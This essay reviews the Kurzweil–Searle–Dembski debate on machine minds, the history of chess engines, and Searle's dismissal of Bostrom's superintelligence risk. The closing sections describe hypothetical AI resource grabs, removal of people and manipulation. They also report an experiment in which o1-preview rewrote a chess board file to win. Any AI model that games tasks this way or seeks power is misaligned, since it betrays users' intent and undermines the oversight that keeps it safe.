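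But purely physical things can have pasts that matter. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is physically identical to a real one, because the right people did not print it. Someone who thinks Mother Teresa was entirely physical can still say that she did her good works and the murderer did not. Dembski has shown that her present state doesn't record her history, but that doesn't mean she has no history.

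The principle is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for materialists in general. Anyone who expects to survive as a backup must believe that a copy with the right pattern is the person, whatever its past. This is very close to what Dembski says of machines. Kurzweil's Ray 2 remembers a childhood that happened to a different body, and Dembski's observation that a machine cannot distinguish a record of a real event from a record of an invented one also applies to Ray 2.

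Dembski's remaining argument about spirituality is that God could not make himself known to a machine. To do so, God would have to change the machine's state. Something besides its parts would then be affecting it, so it would no longer be a machine. This follows from Dembski's definition, but the definition only determines whether he would still call the thing a machine after God acted on it. It doesn't limit what God could do to it.

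### Whether there is something besides the brain

Dembski bases his claim that people are not machines partly on the limits of the evidence from neuroscience. Neuroscientists have found correlations between brain activity and mental states, he says, but correlation is not causation. He cites the British neurologist John Lorber's account of a mathematics student with an IQ of 126 whose brain scan showed a layer of tissue about a millimetre thick instead of the usual 4.5 centimetres. The case is startling, but the student did have brain tissue, and the case is evidence that brains can adapt to a great deal. If a mind could work without any brain tissue, it would be hard to explain why strokes and anaesthetics affect people at all.

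He also proposes a story as a test for computers. A man walks into a bar and asks for a glass of water. The bartender pulls out a gun and shouts at him to leave, and the man says thank you and goes. People can work out that the man had hiccups. Dembski says that computers "haven't a clue", and that AI researchers have given no good reason to think they will ever do better. Today's language models explain the story easily. That proves little, because this old puzzle probably appears many times in their training data, but they can also explain plenty of stories that are new to them.

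Dembski calls the difficulty the frame problem, and a questioner in the online chat asked Kurzweil about it by that name. Kurzweil replied about "frames as discussed by Minsky", which are a way of organising a program's knowledge, not the problem the questioner meant. He went on to agree that rule-based systems would never have the suppleness of human thinking, and said researchers needed to bring pattern recognition to language. This was much closer to what later happened in AI than anything in Dembski's essay.

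Kurzweil called his reply in the volume "Dembski's Outdated Understanding". Dembski had written that predictability was materialism's main virtue, and Kurzweil took him to be thinking of simple, old-fashioned machinery with neatly separable parts. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, Dembski explained that he had meant that materialism is predictable as a philosophy, because it settles in advance what kinds of answer are acceptable. He knew that complicated material systems could behave unpredictably, and mentioned Denton's account of protein folding as an example. A good part of Kurzweil's reply therefore didn't address Dembski's point, though Dembski admitted that the misreading was understandable.

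The rejoinder sets out Kurzweil's position in seven steps, from the evolution of human consciousness by natural selection to the programming of computers with the right "patterns". Dembski disputes the first three because he rejects the standard account of evolution. He quotes biologists who say that nobody has a detailed Darwinian history of any biochemical system. The lack of such a history is not evidence that a designer intervened, and the evidence that people evolved does not depend on knowing every detail. But Dembski says his other objections do not depend on intelligent design, and they deserve separate consideration.

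He doubts that counting synapses measures a brain's complexity, given the variety of chemicals involved and the lack of any central clock. His doubt is reasonable, and it could mean much later dates than Kurzweil predicts, but it doesn't affect the principle. He also denies that matching every brain state with a computer state would make the two equivalent. Matching every spoken word with a written one, he says, does nothing to explain communication.

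But Kurzweil wants the computer to match more than labels. Its states must also follow one another as the brain's do, and it must respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. If physical events in Mozart's brain were enough to determine what he wrote down, such a computer would write the same music. Dembski can avoid this conclusion only by saying that those events were not enough.

Kurzweil had joked that if "extra-material stuff" makes people intelligent, "I'd like to know where I can get some". Dembski answers that Kurzweil already has it, because it is the "I" in that sentence. Kurzweil holds that we experience only patterns, and Dembski asks who "we" are. He argues that if the mind is also a pattern, then patterns interpret other patterns without end, and nobody is there to experience anything. Dembski prefers to think of the brain as a "dynamic text", which thinks when an intelligence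 connected to it interacts with it, just as a book informs when someone reads it.

The question about "we" is the strongest part of the rejoinder. Kurzweil himself says that science cannot detect subjective experience, and he doesn't explain how a pattern comes to have any. The comparison with a book is weaker, because a reader has no effect on which words a book contains, whereas a mind is supposed to move an arm. If Dembski's intelligence affects what the body does, then some neurons must fire when physics and chemistry alone would not have made them fire, and nobody has found such neurons. If it doesn't affect the body, a machine that copied the brain would do everything its owner did, including playing Chopin preludes.

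Dembski accepts the first of these. In the 1999 essay he denies that physical laws are absolute and makes them subject to other principles, such as intelligent agency and divine providence. His objection is therefore metaphysical, and his claims about the limits of computers follow from it. Unlike Searle's objection, it is also open to challenge from evidence. Dembski wrote in 2002 that no neural network or evolved program had understood language better than a three-year-old, and he took this as a sign that intelligence is not computation. By his own reasoning, the progress since then should count as some evidence against his view.

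### Searle among the critics

Searle said that human beings are machines, and his view also makes them machines by Dembski's definition. He believed that processes in the brain cause consciousness, which Dembski thinks nobody has shown. Both men refused to choose between materialism and Descartes's dualism. Searle kept the physical world as science describes it and insisted that consciousness is a real biological feature of it, while Dembski wanted a richer world in which agents are more basic than matter.

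Searle and Dembski differ in how they treat interpretation. Searle rejected the description of the brain as a computer partly because it requires a little man in the head to read the results. Dembski deliberately includes such a reader. Searle would have found this much worse than Kurzweil's mistake, since Kurzweil at least looked for the mind in something physical.

Searle is closer to Denton, who also thinks biology matters. But Searle never held that organisms were a special kind of thing that no engineer could equal. He thought it was a question of fact whether anything other than an organism can have the brain's causal powers. Denton would need to show that nothing else can, and the differences he lists between organisms and machines do not show this.

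So the volume's strongest critic gives its editors little help with their larger case. If Searle is right, strong AI in his sense is false, but human beings are still entirely natural. Conversely, a theist could think that God gives minds to whatever has the right organisation, and so expect Kurzweil's machines to be conscious. Dembski himself came across a view somewhat like the first. His essay attacks the theologian Nancey Murphy, who believes that human beings are purely physical, and that God made them and will resurrect them.

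### Freedom, and what the critics said later

In the chat, Richards suggested changing the subject from consciousness to free choice. He said we directly experience our capacity to choose and are more certain of it than of any theory that denies it. He found it very hard to see how a computer governed by algorithms, perhaps with some randomness added, could have that capacity. A participant who called himself Sulu replied that if the universe is deterministic, people don't have it either, and seem free only because nobody knows enough to predict them.

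Richards was right that determinism isn't obvious. But we experience considering several options and picking one, not the absence of causes. A person whose choice had causes they were unaware of would feel the same. Kurzweil replied that free will is as hard to pin down objectively as subjectivity, and that people would accept machines as responsible for their own decisions. He called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one", and he said the same about consciousness.

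Richards conceded that if we had good reason to think an AI in 2059 was exercising freedom, we would have good reason to credit it with real intelligence. He therefore did not rule out an intelligent machine by definition. But he added that how to recognise freedom is a matter of debate, so he had no agreed test for it, just as Kurzweil had no agreed consciousness detector.

Neither Richards nor Dembski later came to agree with Kurzweil. Asked about the age of spiritual machines in Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003), Dembski called it "a pipe dream" and said there was no evidence that intelligence or understanding had anything to do with computation. In Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019), Richards calls Kurzweil's picture of computers taking over "arresting", but thinks that people who believe it have got carried away.

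By 2024 Dembski was writing at length about artificial general intelligence. Mind Matters' *William Dembski* (2024) reports one instalment titled "Machines vs. Organisms". His 1999 definition had expressly rejected that opposition, which sounds more like Denton. He also argued that AI systems cannot avoid collapse without new information from humans. Researchers have found that models can get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output, which gives his argument some support. But the effect depends on how engineers mix and filter the data, and a system can also get new information without a person by checking its answers against a proof or an experiment.

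## Whether the dispute was about what machines can do

Thomas Ray and Dembski both doubted that machines would do everything Kurzweil expected of them. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Searle instead assumed that computers "both can and will do everything he [Kurzweil] says they can and will do", and objected that such successes are irrelevant to the issues that concern us about human consciousness and cognition. If so, he and Kurzweil could have agreed about what every future machine would do and still disagreed about most of the same things.

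### What Searle conceded

Searle assumed only for the sake of argument that computers would soon be more "intelligent" than people. He thought the book began to "go over the edge" after that point, when Kurzweil turned to downloading minds. In his May reply he said that existing technology offered "no support whatever" for Kurzweil's more spectacular conclusions, but none of his main arguments depends on a computer failing at anything.

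Searle concedes Kurzweil's claims about what computers will do, but not his claims about what scientists will learn about the brain or what will happen to a person whose brain they copy. The table sorts Kurzweil's claims accordingly.

| Kurzweil's claim | What Searle disputes | Searle's position |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power will keep growing exponentially | Neither the capability nor its interpretation | He accepts the growth, but denies that it brings conscious machines any closer |
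| Engineers will reverse engineer the brain | The capability, or at least its timing | Scientists have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness |
| Machines will converse fluently | The interpretation | A machine could do this without understanding anything |
| Machines will convince people that they are conscious | The interpretation | What a machine says about itself is no evidence |
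| People will survive by moving into computers | The interpretation | The machine might run the person's program and experience nothing |
| Machines will be conscious | Whether a program could make them so, which is not a question of capability | A program is not enough, but some other artificial hardware might be |

Searle was prepared to suppose that engineers could scan a brain and run the resulting program, but he doubted that the person would survive the move into a computer. He was therefore not disputing the technical capability, though the claim about survival may look like a claim about what machines can do.

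This helps explain a remark that the computer scientist Bill Joy heard Searle make in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe in 1998. According to WIRED's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Kurzweil was saying that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious. This is a good objection to the forecast that people will become robots, because nobody survives by turning into something that experiences nothing. It would be a poor objection to a forecast only about robots, since they could exist and be very capable without being conscious.

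### Kurzweil's case for a dispute about capability

Kurzweil would have objected to the table's entry on conversation. His charge of contradiction shows that he thought a machine without understanding could not keep up a conversation. He therefore saw the Chinese room as a false claim about what machines can do.

This disagreement is about what machines can do, but a machine's performance alone could not settle it. Kurzweil predicted that machines would become fluent, and Searle assumed as much in his argument. When language models began to pass short Turing tests, Kurzweil could conclude that they understood something, and Searle could conclude that the test required no understanding. Deciding between them would require testing how well a machine talked after both men had agreed that it understood nothing. They might have agreed about a simple chatbot, but not about any machine with a serious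 chance of passing.

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil accused Searle of ignoring a thesis that is also about what people will be able to build. Searle replied that the book hardly discussed how the brain works. He had ended his review by calling the present an age of "neurobiological infancy", in which Moore's Law provides no answers.

Searle doubted one of Kurzweil's forecasts, or at least its timetable, but they were partly talking about different things. Searle wanted to know how the brain produces consciousness, while Kurzweil mainly wanted to know how it recognises patterns and solves problems. Engineers might learn from the brain how to make a machine recognise faces without learning why seeing a face feels like anything.

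Searle returned to the subject in a 2014 review, which New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes at length. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody in artificial intelligence had ever taken seriously the project of building an artificial brain that does what real brains do. Kurzweil had told him fifteen years earlier that something very like this was his primary thesis. Kurzweil had explicitly said that he wanted to re-create the brain's causal powers, even if Searle could object that he planned only a computer model.

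New Savanna's comments mix the question of what machines can do with the question of whether they can be conscious. They suggest that if specifically human biochemistry is essential to the brain's causal powers, machines will never have more than "artificial cleverness", and that if it is not, computers may one day behave just like people. But Searle uses "causal powers" to mean whatever produces consciousness, and biochemistry could be essential to consciousness without affecting how cleverly a machine behaves.

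### How far brain mapping has come

Computing power and knowledge of the brain have advanced at very different rates. In a talk given in November 2000, Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying three numbers. He took a hundred billion neurons, a thousand connections for each, and 200 calculations a second for each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

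He expected computers to reach at least this raw capacity by around 2020. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013, with more than 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, although it was far too expensive for home use. If his estimate is roughly right, then for over a decade scientists have had enough hardware to run a brain but have not known what program to run on it.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive.

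This map is a great advance on anything available in 1999, but a human brain is more than a million times as large as the piece it covers. Searle's doubts about the timetable have therefore held up well. They mattered little for the forecast of fluent machines, because engineers built those without copying a brain. Brain mapping still matters for survival by transfer, which requires a scan of the person's own brain.

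### Kurzweil's proposal for Deep Blue

Kurzweil's ideas about chess, unlike those about brain mapping, can be checked fairly exactly against later events. He and Searle largely agreed about how Deep Blue differed from Kasparov. In Partisan Review (2000), Kurzweil said that Kasparov could consider only a few dozen or a few hundred positions before each move, which is close to Searle's figure. Kasparov could still compete with a machine that examined hundreds of millions of positions a second because he had mastered about a hundred thousand positions over his life and could recognise when a new position resembled one he knew.

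Searle concluded from this contrast that Deep Blue was of no interest for human psychology, while Kurzweil concluded that a chess computer should learn to recognise patterns too. Kurzweil proposed to Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team that they combine the machine's fast search with a neural network trained on every master game of the century. Campbell liked the idea, and they set up an advisory panel to design the project, but IBM cancelled it.

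The natural use for such a network was to replace Deep Blue's hand-written scoring function. It could learn from examples what made a position good by adjusting its connections until its scores matched the results of the games.

### AlphaZero and today's chess engines

In 2017, DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program of roughly this kind, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017). Given a position, AlphaZero's network estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search then explores those moves, using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play, and learned by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result better and to give more weight to the moves the search had chosen.

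After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then among the best conventional chess programs. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Critics complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, which DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

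Kurzweil was right that a trained network would greatly improve a chess program, but wrong that it needed to learn from the masters, since AlphaZero never saw a human game. Nobody had to find out how Kasparov's brain recognised a position either.

Stockfish has since changed in the same direction. Its developers added a small neural network for scoring positions in 2020 and removed the hand-written scoring function in a version released in February 2024. It still searches millions of positions a second, so it is even closer than AlphaZero to the mixture of brute force and pattern recognition that Kurzweil proposed.

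Recent versions of Stockfish have ratings above 3,600 on a leading list for computers, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the usual formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game. With a gap of about 700 points, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. The comparison is rough because computers earn their ratings against one another. But hardly anybody now doubts the result, and Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines* (2023) describes losing to a computer as "normal and expected".

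Another experiment tested pattern recognition almost by itself. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network to pick moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast online games. It had learned from Stockfish's judgments of millions of positions, so its skill came indirectly from a great deal of searching.

### What chess leaves open

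Searle's argument about understanding applies to AlphaZero as well as Deep Blue, since the man in the chess room could follow either program without knowing he was playing chess. We cannot tell from AlphaZero's results whether it experiences anything.

Searle remarked that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers. This was reasonable for Deep Blue, because people had chosen the factors it used to judge a position, but it fits newer programs less well. AlphaZero's engineers wrote a learning procedure and chose no such factors. They deserve credit for building it, but they could not have told it which move to play, and often could not have explained why it chose a particular move.

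Searle also went too far in calling such successes irrelevant to human cognition. Kasparov recalled in The New York Review of Books that many AI researchers were dismayed that Deep Blue had won by playing like a machine, because they had dreamed of a computer that played with human creativity and intuition. Its victory showed that beating a world champion does not require thinking like one, which is a discovery about human thinking as well as chess. However, this discovery also supports Searle's view that a machine can match a person's results by very different means.

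Kurzweil had predicted that once computers won at chess, people would decide that chess had never been important. Searle saw no reason why they should. He compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football through any human defence. We would learn nothing from such a robot about how well people play football. Searle was right that people would go on caring about chess. They still follow Carlsen's games, although a program on an ordinary laptop could beat him.

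Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue was close to Searle's. Cardiff University quotes him as saying that it was as intelligent as an alarm clock, and that losing to a "$10 million alarm clock" had not made him feel any better.

### Joy and the danger of capable machines

The argument between Searle and Kurzweil in the Lake Tahoe bar affected Joy more than it affected either of them. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He dates his unease about the dangers of new technology to the day he met Kurzweil there in the autumn of 1998. In April 2000 he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species".

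Joy took Kurzweil's forecasts of what machines would be able to do seriously and drew a much gloomier conclusion from them. His fear did not depend on whether Searle was right about consciousness. He was especially worried about things that could copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and tiny machines, which could spread out of control without having any experiences.

In his November 2000 talk, Kurzweil said he had expected his exchange with Searle to be more controversial than his conversation with Joy, but "not as many people are interested in the controversy about consciousness". He rejected Joy's proposal to give up broad areas of research such as nanotechnology because he considered it unrealistic and "basically totalitarian". But when other speakers said the technology Joy feared was impossible or very distant, Kurzweil usually defended Joy.

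At Harvard, for example, a Nobel prize-winning scientist told them that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away and so nothing to worry about. Kurzweil accepted a hundred years as a fair estimate at the current rate of progress. But he believed that the rate doubled every decade, so that the same progress would take only 20 or 25 years. If the rate doubles smoothly, the progress made in *T* years, measured in years at the starting rate, is

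(10 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1).

This reaches 100 after about 30 years, so Kurzweil's figure was a little optimistic even on his own assumption. The assumption is much more doubtful, since people don't agree on how to measure the overall rate of technical progress.

The dispute over nanotechnology was about what the technology could do and when, so better evidence could have changed either man's mind. Searle's objection to Kurzweil was different because Searle did not expect the machines to fail.

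### Searle on superintelligence

In 2014 Searle used his views on the mind to draw a conclusion about the danger from computers. "What Your Computer Can't Know", in The New York Review of Books of 9 October, reviewed *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom and *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, both Oxford philosophers. Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that the prospect of such computers killing us "all by themselves" was "not a real danger".

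The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the main passages. The institute (MIRI) works on the risks of advanced AI and largely shares Bostrom's concerns.

1. People fear that a superintelligent computer will set out to destroy them from malicious motives.
2. Only something conscious can really have motives.
3. Computers are not conscious, and merely behave as if they had beliefs and desires.
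4. So computers will not set out to destroy anyone, and the danger is not real.

Searle admitted that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He also found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognised, and denied only that machines would do so on their own.

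If only conscious things have motives and computers are not conscious, then computers feel no malice. But to conclude that they are therefore not dangerous, Searle would also have to show that a machine without real motives could not do what a malicious one would do. In 1999 he had assumed that unconscious machines could match any performance Kurzweil predicted.

Searle would have had a better argument against fearing mindless machines if he had shared Kurzweil's view of understanding. On that view, a machine that understood nothing would be bound to give itself away in conversation, so it would also have trouble deceiving people or carrying out a complicated plan against them. But Searle had spent decades arguing that a machine could perform perfectly without understanding anything. Anyone who accepts this has more reason to worry about mindless machines, because lacking a mind would not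 limit what they could do.

Searle also misjudged Bostrom's forecast. He described Bostrom as warning of an "impending apocalypse" from intelligent computers, which sounds more like Kurzweil's timetable. MIRI points out that Bostrom was less confident than the AI experts surveyed in 2013. Their median estimates were a 50% chance by 2050, and a 90% chance by 2070, of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to a later arrival.

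### Whether harm needs malice

Bostrom's argument does not depend on consciousness. As MIRI notes, his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a machine has experiences. In a footnote, he calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns, though he thinks a machine could have it. Searle's review doesn't mention either passage.

Bostrom was worried about a machine that is very good at finding ways to reach a goal and indifferent to everything else. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would help it calculate more digits, and people might take its computers away or switch it off. So it would have a reason to acquire resources and remove anyone who threatened its work, even if it didn't hate them.

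Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained part of the problem mathematically in a reply that MIRI quotes. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a heating controller whose objective includes temperature and cost but not air quality may close every vent in the building to save a little heat, leaving the people inside short of fresh air.

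It is natural to say that the controller "wants" to save money. Searle would reject the word, perhaps rightly, but the controller would still have closed the vents. MIRI makes the same point with chess. If a person is trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush them, they will care how well Deep Blue plays, not whether it is literally playing chess.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Searle before the review's cover date. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) argues that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He quotes Searle's statement that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant". This is slightly unfair, since Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, not how to judge whether a machine is safe. But Hibbard's main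 point is sound. He adds that a machine seeking approval might manipulate the people who give it, and that people competing with one another may use powerful machines carelessly.

Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he described them as no cleverer than a toaster, yet able to outperform people at more and more tasks. He thought they succeeded largely because people had adapted the world to suit them, and that the pressing problem was what this adaptation was enabling them to do. Searle's reply addressed Floridi's theory of information but not this point.

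Searle might say that he had allowed for dangerous machines all along. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, a summary of the review, Levine takes him to mean that computers are dangerous only insofar as people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. But fire can also spread by accident. If "misuse" includes honest mistakes by designers, Searle's position is compatible with that of Bostrom, who was largely worried about such mistakes, and it no longer supports the reassurance that the danger is not real.

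This reassurance could affect whether people work on AI. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, whether Searle's arguments meant that many of them were wasting their time on AI. They would be if unconscious machines could not cause serious harm by themselves, but Searle's arguments do not show that.

A much simpler program has already caused harm without having a motive. MIRI recounts that in 2012 faulty code in trading software at the American firm Knight Capital made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Nobody had intended these trades. But the software was following bad instructions, not working out for itself how to reach a goal.

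A chess experiment comes closer to what Bostrom had in mind. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer where the game took place. In some games OpenAI's model o1-preview rewrote the file that recorded the position instead of trying to find better moves. It gave itself a winning position, and Stockfish resigned.

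This was a modest test, since nobody was harmed and the researchers had not forbidden the model to edit the file. But the model had found a way to win that a request to win at chess does not ordinarily cover. Searle would say that it had no desire to win and did not know what chess was. He could be right about both, but anyone who gave such a system control of something more important than a chess game would still need precautions.
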